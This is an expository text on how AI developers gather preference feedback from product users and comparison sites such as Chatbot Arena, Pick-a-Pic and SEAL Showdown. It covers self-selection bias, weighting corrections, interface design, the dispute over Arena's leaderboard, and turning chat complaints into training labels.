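Product users choose their own topics, which would help if people mostly judged answers on subjects they knew well. Results from a Chinese data-collection site give some reason to doubt that they do. *Cognitive Bias and Reassignment* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes the site. Contributors choose a task, write a question and pick the best of three models' answers, or write their own if none is good enough. Expert reviewers accept or reject each entry. Contributors are paid in cash or points for accepted entries, but they choose their own work, as product users do.

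More than 10,000 people joined within six months. Gao and colleagues analysed 371 of them, each of whom had submitted at least 30 entries. Together, these 371 people produced 46,224 entries in March and April 2024. Many worked hard on tasks where reviewers often rejected their entries. People with doctorates made up 81.75% of the participants in the "Weak Correlation Reasoning" task, compared with an average of 14.4% across tasks. Reviewers accepted 42.9% of their entries on that task and 50.8% of their entries overall.

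Gao and colleagues see this as an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate how good they are. But they inferred confidence from the tasks contributors chose, and don't report asking contributors how good they thought they were. Someone might choose a hard task because it is interesting or pays more, and rewards on this site did vary with difficulty.

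Qualifications were also a poor guide to who would do well. The median acceptance rate was about 70% for contributors with a high-school education, 45% for those with a bachelor's degree, and 30% for people from medical fields. These groups chose different tasks, so the figures don't show that education makes anyone worse at the work. Reviewers also judged the whole entry, including the question, so they could reject an entry even if the contributor had picked the best answer.

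The researchers then trained a small language model to match groups of contributors with suitable tasks. On past records, training raised the model's accuracy from 45.0% to 61.1%, and the expected reward per submission rose by 20.7%. The paper's introduction reports a 35.78% rise in contributors' pass rate, but that number is the relative gain in matching accuracy. The researchers left a live trial for later work.

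### Which users respond

Paid raters label the items the developer sends them, whereas most product users give no feedback. The users who do may differ from those who don't, which is called self-selection. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them satisfy the user. If 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer gets 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The approval rate is 16 out of 36, or 44%, even though 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

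A developer who knows both click rates can easily correct this. Dividing each count by its click rate gives 16/0.02 = 800 satisfied users and 20/0.10 = 200 dissatisfied ones, which restores the 80%. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is a person's chance of responding, and responses from people who were less likely to respond count for more. Here each thumbs-up stands for 50 users and each thumbs-down for 10.

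The developer can't work out the click rates from the clicks, because every row of this table would produce exactly 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from 1,000 answers.

| Users who were satisfied | Click rate of satisfied users | Click rate of dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 44.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 66.7% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 20% |

Collecting more clicks doesn't help, because 1,600 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down from 100,000 answers would fit every row equally well. What the developer needs is the ratio between the two click rates. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to click as satisfied users, then

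odds that a user was satisfied = k × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

In the example, k is 5 and the ratio of thumbs is 0.8, so the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

Published click rates don't reveal k either. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied the logs of 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think people have little motivation to interrupt their work to rate an answer. The 0.6% rate combines satisfied and dissatisfied users, and calculating a separate rate for each group would require knowing how the users who didn't rate felt.

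Some evidence suggests that satisfied users are especially unlikely to give feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, because people often end the conversation once they are satisfied. That figure comes from written messages, though, and people may use feedback buttons differently.

The most reliable solution is to ask a random sample of users. If 400 randomly chosen users all replied, the share who said they were satisfied would usually be within four points of the true 80%, without any weighting. The developer could also compare this result with the ordinary clicks to estimate k, then use k to correct later clicks as long as people's habits stay the same.

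Some of the people asked will not reply, but this causes little error if satisfied and dissatisfied users reply at similar rates. If all 1,000 users are asked, and 50% of the 800 satisfied users and 60% of the 200 dissatisfied users reply, 400 of the 520 replies will be favorable, or 77%. The true figure is 80%, so the error is 3 points instead of 36.

Self-selection doesn't necessarily spoil a comparison between two models, but it can if their users click at different rates. Suppose a second model satisfies 70% of its users, and both satisfied and dissatisfied users click at the same rates as before. It gets 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 32%, so it still ranks below the first model, which got 44%. But if its bad answers are dull instead of infuriating, and only 4% of its dissatisfied users click, it gets 14 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down. Its approval rate is then 54%,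 and it appears to be the better model.

### Correcting for silence without a random sample

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco tried to estimate user satisfaction from clicks on feedback buttons and some general assumptions about how people use them. They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer out of ten. They counted scores of seven or more as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users' clicks, making dissatisfied users one to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

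| Method | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|
| True value, according to GPT-4's scores | 62.5% |
| Simple average of the clicks | 26.2% |
| Weighting by each topic's overall click rate | 37.9% |
| Statistical model with assumptions about click rates | 54.8% |

Weighting did poorly here because it used one click rate for everyone within a topic. In the worked example, dividing both counts by the overall rate of 3.6% would give 444 satisfied users and 556 dissatisfied ones, so the satisfied share would still be 44%. This kind of weighting can correct for some topics attracting more clicks than others, but not for dissatisfied users clicking more than satisfied ones.

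The best method assumed that satisfied users click about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click, while allowing both numbers to vary by topic. Its 95% interval ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, the interval contained the true value every time, but it was typically about 40 points wide, so a developer could hardly use it to tell a good product from a mediocre one.

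The simulated data also fit these assumptions well. Satisfied users' click rates were spread evenly from 2% to 12%, averaging exactly the 7% the method assumed. When the researchers made satisfied and dissatisfied users equally likely to click, the simple average was off by 2.5 points. The corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points because the method corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

For real products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest supposing that about half of all answers are satisfactory and setting the assumptions from the counts on the product's dashboard. In the worked example, this makes k equal to 20/16, or 1.25. The formula above then gives odds of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, or 50% satisfaction, which is just the original supposition. They argue that the procedure isn't circular, because the assumptions are loose enough to allow for a wide range of true values. Loose assumptions do reflect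 the uncertainty, but they don't make the central estimate any better informed. The researchers also refer to unnamed industry surveys that put k between 1.5 and 6, which in the worked example allows satisfaction to be anywhere from 55% to 83%.

Morandi and Viswanathan mention a real deployment in which the quality estimated from feedback was 34% and the "recovered true quality" was 83%. The example comes from an earlier technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the word "recovered" suggests that the 83% is itself an estimate. They also advise checking the result against a small set of answers that people have judged directly, which is close to asking a random sample in the first place.

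People who build recommender systems have the same problem, because viewers rate only some of the films they watch. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), inverse propensity weighting in that field depends heavily on accurate propensities, and its estimates vary a lot by chance. Both weaknesses appear in the worked example. If the developer thinks satisfied users click 1% of the time when the real rate is 2%, the corrected estimate is 89%. If the developer has the right rates but only 12 satisfied users happen to click instead of 16, the estimate falls to 75%. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 25 users per click, the estimate is 67%.

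### Who is missing from each pool

Even if every user responded, the developer would learn only about people who use the product. In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu (*Constraining Participation*, 2024) surveyed 526 people, aiming to reach ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited through social media, online forums and Prolific, so the sample may not match everyone who gave feedback at the time. ChatGPT's audience has also become much broader since then.

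Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons limit what users can contribute. The buttons encourage each user to make a quick judgement about a single answer. They give groups of users no way to discuss a problem, or to say that a model shouldn't be doing a task at all.

Chiang and colleagues expect Chatbot Arena's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. Their conversations are in over 100 languages, but 77% are in English. Kirstain and colleagues found their users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. When they wrote the paper, 6,394 people had made 968,965 choices between pictures, an average of about 150 each. Far more people influenced this dataset than Anthropic's, which had 143 contributors, but the users who most enjoyed the app probably still had the most influence.

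People who dislike a product may stop using it, so later data won't include their opinions. Nam and colleagues used software to rate the tone of developers' messages to the coding assistant. Developers whose messages were more negative over four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons. But if a product drives away its critics, its approval rate could rise without the product getting any better.

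Paid pools leave out other people, including those who don't need the money, specialists who can earn more elsewhere, and anyone outside the countries and languages in which the contractor recruits. The developer has more control over these gaps, because it decides whom to hire. For example, PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, and Community Alignment recruited annotators from five. But PRISM averages only 20 people per country, too few to learn much about most of those countries, and Community Alignment leaves out most of the world.

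A developer can partly correct an unbalanced pool by giving some votes more weight. Suppose people over 35 cast 100 of 1,000 votes but make up 60% of the people the model is meant to serve. Counting each of their votes six times, and everyone else's 0.44 times, restores the balance. It also makes the result less precise, because 100 votes now account for 60% of the total. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted votes give about as much precision as 265 unweighted ones. The correction assumes that the over-35s who voted resemble those who didn't, and it can't be used for a group that cast no votes.

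### Cost and timing

Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might deliver labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the developer should expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones while the two sides work out what good labels look like. Preference labels work best when they compare outputs from the model in training or a closely related one, but developers have to book raters for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. If the model isn't ready when the raters are, the developer may pay for labels on outputs from the wrong model.

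Users rate whatever model the product is running, so their labels stay up to date without a contract. But a developer can't safely show customers every unfinished model, and if users rated 0.6% of answers, as Google's did, collecting 100,000 ratings would take nearly 17 million answers. Chatbot Arena and Pick-a-Pic got far more votes per answer by building their sites around comparing outputs. They gave visitors free access to the models in exchange, so someone still had to pay for the computing.

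Developers can also combine the two sources. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue, added more labelled comparisons, and trained reward models on both. They say these reward models made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. Users are well placed to find such failures because they ask many different questions, and a developer can pay someone to check whether a complaint is right.

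## Designing the app and the comparison screen

An app that collects preference labels has to attract users, show them outputs to compare and record their choices, and each step can add or remove bias. Pick-a-Pic and Chatbot Arena handle these steps differently. A third system, Showdown, owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, occasionally prompts users to vote during ordinary chats.

### One Pick-a-Pic session

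A user logs in with a Gmail or Discord account, agrees to let the researchers publish their prompts and choices, and types a prompt such as "a castle at dusk". The app blocks prompts that contain phrases from a list of unsuitable terms. It then generates two pictures, using several image models and varying how closely each picture should follow the prompt. The user clicks the better picture or declares a tie. The app then keeps the preferred picture and replaces the other with a new one. This repeats until the user edits or clears the prompt. The app stores every choice as a separate label.

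The user gets a better image as the session goes on, and the researchers get many labels from one prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had 66,798 prompts when they wrote their paper, with an average of 14.5 choices per prompt.

Keeping the winner makes these labels depend on one another. Suppose castle A beats B, then beats C, then loses to D. All three labels involve A, so if the user liked A only because of a red flag on its tower, that one detail influences all three.

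The kept picture also has an advantage in later rounds because it has already won. If the user ranks pictures consistently and they all come from the same model, the kept picture wins the second comparison two thirds of the time, because the newest of three pictures has a one in three chance of being the best. By the same reasoning, it wins the third comparison three quarters of the time. Users may also grow attached to a picture they have already picked, which would look much the same in the data.

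This can exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose model X's pictures beat model Y's 60% of the time when both are new, and either model's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points when its picture is the kept one. If X supplied the kept picture in 60% of their later comparisons, it would win 62% of them (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%). Researchers could avoid the problem by using only the first comparison for each prompt, but they would lose about 93% of the labels.

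### Recruitment, login and consent

Kirstain and colleagues advertised on social media to find users with their own reasons for making pictures, but this method favors people who already follow AI tools. Gu (2025) similarly complains in *Introducing SEAL Showdown* that public chatbot leaderboards rely heavily on hobbyists.

Showdown's voters come from Outlier, Scale's labelling platform. Scale gives them a free chat app with access to leading models. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), Gu describes participation as voluntary and unpaid. The voters are therefore users while they chat, even if Scale pays them to label at other times.

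Scale knows more about its voters than an open website would. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), their median age is 31, and 88.6% have attended or are attending college. Scale also says that more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but its "professional" group can include people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. These voters are much more educated than the general public, though they may not be hobbyists.

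Which model wins can depend on who votes. Gu reports that ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, while Gemini tied with Claude and ChatGPT among those over 50.

Requiring a login makes it harder for one person to vote many times. Pick-a-Pic's login mostly deters casual abuse, because anyone can open a second Gmail account. Its benefit is hard to measure, since an undetected duplicate account looks like an ordinary user. Scale goes further by verifying its users and allowing each person only one account. Logins also exclude people who don't want to identify themselves.

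Asking for consent protects users but can change what they write. Pick-a-Pic and Chatbot Arena require users to agree that their data may become public, and users who know this will probably avoid asking about their health or finances. Pick-a-Pic replaces user identities with anonymous codes, which helps only if the prompt doesn't reveal who wrote it.

Scale doesn't give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, and it waits at least 60 days before sharing similar data. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the current voters' tastes. It also prevents outsiders from checking the ranking against the votes.

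### Prompts and the number of outputs

All three systems let users write their own prompts, so the topics depend on who uses them and why. Chiang and colleagues sorted Chatbot Arena's prompts into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1% of the total.

They also showed how much the mix of topics matters. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations. The exact figures are doubtful because GPT-4-Turbo is closely related to GPT-4, but a general bias toward GPT-4 wouldn't explain such a large difference between topics.

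A site where people mostly chat would therefore make these two models look closer than a site for programmers would. On Showdown, coding makes up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%. In its newer voice version, chitchat makes up 40%.

The developer also has to decide how many outputs to show. When a user picks the best of four pictures, the developer learns that the user prefers it to each of the other three, so one click gives three labels. But the user has more to compare, and all three labels depend on the same click.

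Kirstain and colleagues tested three layouts: four pictures without a tie button, two pictures without one, and two pictures with one. The third layout did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters, but they don't report how large the differences were.

Agreement between raters can be a misleading way to compare layouts because it partly depends on the number of buttons. Two people clicking at random agree half the time with two choices and a quarter of the time with four. Adding a tie button to a two-picture layout lowers random agreement to a third, so random agreement did not favor the winning layout over the version without ties.

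### Hiding the models and ordering the answers

A user who knows which company made an answer may vote for the company. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, a practice called blinding. Users can still ask a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues discard conversations that contain words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". This also removes innocent questions about those companies. Blinding can't stop users from recognising a model's style, which they can learn from seeing the names after each vote.

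Blinding is harder on Showdown, because one of the two answers comes from the model the user has already been talking to. In the voice version, the user could recognise its voice. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale gives the current model a new voice for the comparison. Scale also matches the gender of the two voices, so that a preference for male or female voices can't decide the vote.

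The researchers then estimated how much coming from the user's current model helped an answer win. The effect was close to zero, which they see as evidence that changing the voice works. But the effect was almost the same, 0.01 on the Bradley–Terry scale, when users spoke their prompts and read the answers as text. That version had no voice to disguise, so users may have no loyalty to their current model. Leaving the voice unchanged in a random share of comparisons would test this.

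Since March 2026, Chatbot Arena, which a company called Arena now runs, has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that a model had an advantage when a model from the same organisation had written the earlier turns. Users may have recognised and preferred the style, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model started.

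Arena also found that voters in these chats favored the answer on the left. Assigning the models to positions at random cancels this bias over many votes. In a spoken comparison, the user has to hear one answer first, and Voice Showdown always plays answer A before answer B. The measured advantage for A was 0.05, which turns an even contest into about 51 to 49.

Speed can also affect votes. On the text version of Showdown, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but warns that an unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the pattern. The voice version holds back the faster answer until the slower one is ready to start. This keeps differences in starting delay from affecting votes, but it also hides a real fault, because long pauses make a spoken conversation awkward.

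### Ties and undecided users

Tie buttons mainly protect against bias from people who have no preference. Suppose 40 out of 100 users prefer answer A, 20 prefer answer B, which is longer, and 40 can't decide.

| What happens to the undecided users | A's recorded win rate |
|---|---|
| They choose a tie, which counts as half a win for each answer | 60% |
| They have to choose, and click at random | 60% |
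| They have to choose, and all pick the longer answer | 40% |
| They skip the vote, and the developer ignores them | 67% |

A forced choice does the most harm when undecided users share a bias. These users are probably the easiest to influence, because they have no preference to outweigh the bias.

Ignoring skips makes the leading answer's margin look larger, because only people with an opinion are counted. Arena leaves skips out when it turns one-model chats into comparisons, so every vote it counts is for one answer or the other. But people also skip because they are busy, so counting every skip as a tie would be wrong too.

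A tie button gives people who haven't read the answers an easy option. It also doesn't record whether both answers were good or both were useless. Chatbot Arena therefore has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and Showdown has "both good" and "both bad". Scale counts either Showdown vote as half a win for each model, so the distinction doesn't affect its ranking. It can still help developers find prompts that both models answer badly, although people may press "both are bad" more readily as their standards rise.

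### When to ask

Chatbot Arena's visitors come to compare models and can keep chatting until they prefer one. In the 2024 data, conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes compared the models' first replies.

Showdown instead interrupts a conversation that the user was having anyway. It lets the user skip the comparison before seeing either answer. If people could skip after reading, they might do so whenever the answers were dull or hard to tell apart, and the remaining votes would exaggerate the differences between models. Skipping in advance avoids this, but people in a hurry will still be missing from the data.

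After the vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer, and the app encourages the user to switch to the model that wrote it. In a tie, it continues from the current model's answer. Users therefore have a reason to choose carefully, because their vote affects the rest of the conversation. But they may choose the answer that best suits that conversation, even if the other is more accurate.

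The voice version interrupts fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, and never after prompts shorter than five seconds or fillers such as "okay" and "thanks". These rules limit annoyance and avoid votes on trivial exchanges. Skipping short prompts probably also hides some mistakes, since Gosai and colleagues found that they were especially good at revealing when a model had misheard the user. More than half of the comparisons come after the first turn, so the votes also reflect how well models handle longer conversations.

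Users can't vote until they have listened to at least three seconds of each answer. Three seconds is enough for only a few words, so a user could easily judge the voice and miss an error later in the answer. After voting, users say whether the losing model misheard them, gave a poor answer or sounded worse. Scale doesn't use these reasons in the ranking, but they could help show how many votes depend on sound alone.

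Interrupting people could also have changed which models they preferred. GPT-5 ranked surprisingly low in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, but it also lost to most opponents when annotators wrote prompts specifically to test it, so the interruptions are unlikely to explain its low rank.

### Limits on each user

Pick-a-Pic limited each user to 1,000 interactions, although the researchers occasionally raised the limit. The version they used for training had 583,747 labels from 4,375 people. If 100 people had each contributed 1,000 labels, 2% of the users would have supplied 17% of the data. The cap stops one person from supplying most of the data, but still lets a small group of enthusiasts have a lot of influence.

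Showdown spreads its votes more widely. About 60% of participants have voted three times or fewer, and people with fewer than 20 votes account for 95.3% of the total. Infrequent requests for votes have much the same effect as a strict cap on votes per person, without turning keen users away.

Kirstain and colleagues also banned users who judged pictures unreasonably fast, ran several copies of the app at once or generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. The speed rule is meant to catch careless clicking, but people can often choose between two pictures at a glance. A strict limit would therefore remove some sincere users, while a lenient one would miss anyone who waits a few seconds before clicking at random. Later checks can look for odd voting patterns that speed doesn't reveal.

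PickScore's test set also limited each person's influence by using 500 prompts from 500 different users, with only one comparison per prompt. The researchers built a validation set of the same size in the same way, for tuning.

The training data excluded the test prompts but could include other prompts from the same users. A user might have typed "a castle at dusk" and then changed it to "a castle at dusk, oil painting", with one version in the training data and the other in the test. PickScore may therefore do worse on new users than it did on the test. Keeping all of a test user's prompts out of the training data would make it possible to measure any difference.

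Kirstain and colleagues weighted each training label by one over the number of labels for its prompt. If a prompt has 50 labels, each gets a fiftieth of the weight given to the only label of another prompt, so both prompts have about the same total influence. This also reduces the harm from a long run of comparisons involving the same kept picture.

The weights balance influence across prompts but not across users, so someone who writes 200 prompts still has about 200 times the influence of someone who writes one. To make users count equally, a developer would also have to divide each weight by the number of prompts that user wrote.

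### Choosing which pair to show

With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, and showing them all equally often wastes votes on contests whose results are already clear. Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing pairs according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty:

chance of showing a pair ∝ s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and s measures how much those votes vary. The first term is the current standard error of the pair's win rate, and the second is what it would be after another vote. If the votes are equally close for two pairs, the one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as the one with 400. If two pairs have the same number of votes, one with an even split is about 1.7 times as likely to appear as one that splits 90 to 10.

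The researchers tested this rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes.

| What they estimated | Votes needed with random pairs | Votes needed with adaptive pairs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate for each pair of models | 6,800 | 4,400 | 35% |
| One Bradley–Terry score per model | 17,200 | 16,400 | 5% |

The large saving applies to the win rates of individual pairs. The leaderboard ranks models by their Bradley–Terry scores, for which the rule saves only about 5%. The Bradley–Terry model already uses results from other pairs to predict the result for a pair with few votes, so extra votes on that pair add less. The simulated voters also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which real voters don't.

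Showing some pairs more often can distort a ranking if the calculation treats every vote equally. Suppose model A wins 50% of its votes against B and 90% against C, and the site shows A against B 80% of the time and A against C the other 20%. A's overall win rate would be 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), compared with 70% if the two pairs appeared equally often.

Chiang and colleagues correct this with the inverse weighting described in the previous section, using each pair's chance of being shown as the propensity. In a sample of 1,000 votes, the 800 for the first pair would count 1.25 times each and the 200 for the second would count five times each. Each pair then has a total weight of 1,000, and the average returns to 70%. The weighting also makes the result less precise.

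Bradley–Terry scores need this correction for unequal sampling only because one score per model can't perfectly predict every contest. Real models have different strengths against different opponents.

Scale can't choose pairs as freely in Showdown, because one of the two models must be the one the user is already talking to. It first draws a pool of useful pairs with the same rule, then looks for users who are chatting with either model in a pair. This spreads comparisons across models more evenly than the models' popularity would, although it doesn't match the rule exactly. Including the user's current model also means that many votes on a model come from people who chose to use it and may use it for tasks it does well.

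### The dispute over Chatbot Arena's ranking

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data covering two million Chatbot Arena comparisons and 243 models. They argue that the organisers departed from their own adaptive rule and favoured large companies. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

The researchers found that on its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. They collected about 5,800 comparisons over three months. If they collected them evenly, each day had only about 65, so the daily peaks are rough estimates, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

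Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. This is a natural choice for a product that needs people to return, but it conflicts with showing the pairs whose results are least certain. Correct weighting can keep the extra appearances from biasing the scores, but appearing more often still has the benefit of access to more of the site's prompts.

To estimate how much that access could help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data. Increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that an AI judge had decided these results without human votes. The experiment therefore shows that the data can help a model do better on Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't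 show how far the model would rise on the actual leaderboard.

The two sides' figures for the share of data that open models received are also close once open-weight models are counted. These are models whose developers release the model but not everything needed to recreate it. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for those and another 29.7% for open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%.

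The most serious criticism is that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under false names, then release only the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the model with the highest score favors models whose scores are high partly by chance. If 10 identical models each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. With 27 models, it will be about 20 points too high.

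Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap and that such a gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from that noise.

Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Here the higher score may also mean that voters liked that version more. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. But the version that wins the most votes on one site may be the one that best suits that site's voters, including their bias toward long or confident answers.

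The size of the effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues say in one part of their paper that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model, and an 11-point lead means about 52%.

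New votes remove the luck if they come to outweigh the old ones, but a company with more versions to choose from still has an advantage. In its first response on social media, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that companies could still choose which version to release after seeing the scores.

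Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, with no announcement, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Removing models can weaken a ranking, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on chains of comparisons. If a retired model mostly faced opponents that have also been retired, few votes connect it to the current models. Its old votes also reflect the prompts and standards of the time.

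Arena has since adopted some of the suggested changes. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

The policy makes public models equally likely to appear in most cases, rather than returning to the adaptive rule. It allows adjustments to protect the leaderboard and improve users' experience. An earlier version from April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. Arena says its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs, but weighting can't correct for which versions a company decides to release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private test and limit how many versions a company can test at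 once, and they suggested a maximum of three. Arena still lets companies test several versions, and it gives the results for unreleased ones only to the company that made them.

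## Turning thumbs and follow-up messages into labels

A preference label compares two answers, but most products show the user only one, so developers have to process the hearts, thumbs and complaints from ordinary use before training on them. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from behaviour, such as a request to redo an answer.

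Explicit feedback is the easiest kind to turn into labels. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat product in which users can put a heart on an answer. The researchers score each answer 1 for positive feedback and 0 for negative. Hearts don't show what users liked about an answer, but the researchers chose them because they are common enough to train on, have a clear meaning, and correlate with signs of lasting satisfaction, such as users coming back.

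Written replies often contain more detail than thumbs. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." The paper's method learns from this complaint without a second answer. The model calculates how likely each word of its old answer was, first without the complaint and then with it. Training lowers the probability of the words that the complaint made less likely, which here should be "water is wet".

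*UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind this kind of learning, which is that when a message contains feedback, the next answer will on average satisfy the user more than the last one. This can be false in any single conversation, because the model may misunderstand, the user may have moved on to the next part of the task, or their goals may have changed.

### One conversation in WildFeedback

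*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for turning such replies into full preference pairs. It used WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. The steps are easier to follow with an example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), in which a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and later says that it should be vegan.

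GPT-4 first checks each of the user's messages against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks and praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out an error or asking for a revision. It would probably mark the vegan message as a request for revision. GPT-4 then summarises what the user wanted, perhaps as "The user prefers vegan recipes."

The original recipe becomes the rejected answer, and the conversation up to that point becomes the prompt. GPT-4 writes the preferred answer, and its instructions include the summary and a reminder that the response should be safe. In the finished example, the prompt is a request for a pasta recipe, the rejected answer is an ordinary recipe, and the preferred answer is a vegan one.

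A general chatbot shouldn't learn this, because the original request didn't mention vegan food. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had another model sort real complaints into those that would improve the answer for anyone and those that were personal, and only 47.9% were in the first group. Shi and colleagues describe no such filter for their training pairs, but they did choose test cases in which the user's wishes resembled those of other users with similar requests.

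They found dissatisfied messages in 13,582 of 148,715 conversations and satisfied messages in 5,447. They built 20,281 preference pairs, and also made versions of the pairs in which the small model they were training wrote both answers.

### Where the AI's own biases can enter

The user in this example rejected one recipe and never saw the other. GPT-4 supplied the rest of the label and then helped test the result.

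| Step | What GPT-4 does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides which messages show dissatisfaction | It may miss some kinds of complaint more than others |
| Interpretation | Summarises what the user wanted | It may turn a one-off request into a general preference |
| Writing | Writes the preferred answer | Its own style appears in every preferred answer |
| Testing | Judges the trained models | It may favor answers that resemble its own |

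To check GPT-4's labels, four people labelled 50 conversations containing over 500 messages. When GPT-4 flagged a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83.3% of the time, but it found only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages. The developer just loses some data if GPT-4 misses complaints at random, but the labels will over-represent angry users if it mostly misses polite ones. Shi and colleagues don't report which kinds it missed. People also found the task hard, scoring 0.54 with each other on dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 scored 0.50 against their final labels.

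The missed complaints also make the feedback look more balanced than it is. GPT-4 flagged 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. If its error rates in the 50 conversations hold for the rest, there were about 48,000 dissatisfied messages, and the ratio was nearly 6 to 1.

The rewritten answers weren't always what the user had asked for either. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 compared the preferred and rejected answers using the user's inferred wishes as a checklist. Just over 70% of the preferred answers written by GPT-4 passed, compared with about half of those written by the smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed but kept all of GPT-4's, so in nearly 30% of GPT-4's pairs the preferred answer may not suit the user.

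It is also hard to tell how much the users contributed to the result. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on a dataset with no user feedback, in which GPT-4 wrote two answers to each prompt and picked the better one. The table shows how often each model's answers won on AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses an AI judge and adjusts for answer length.

| Model | Before training | GPT-4's own choices | WildFeedback |
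|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA 3 | 22.9% | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |

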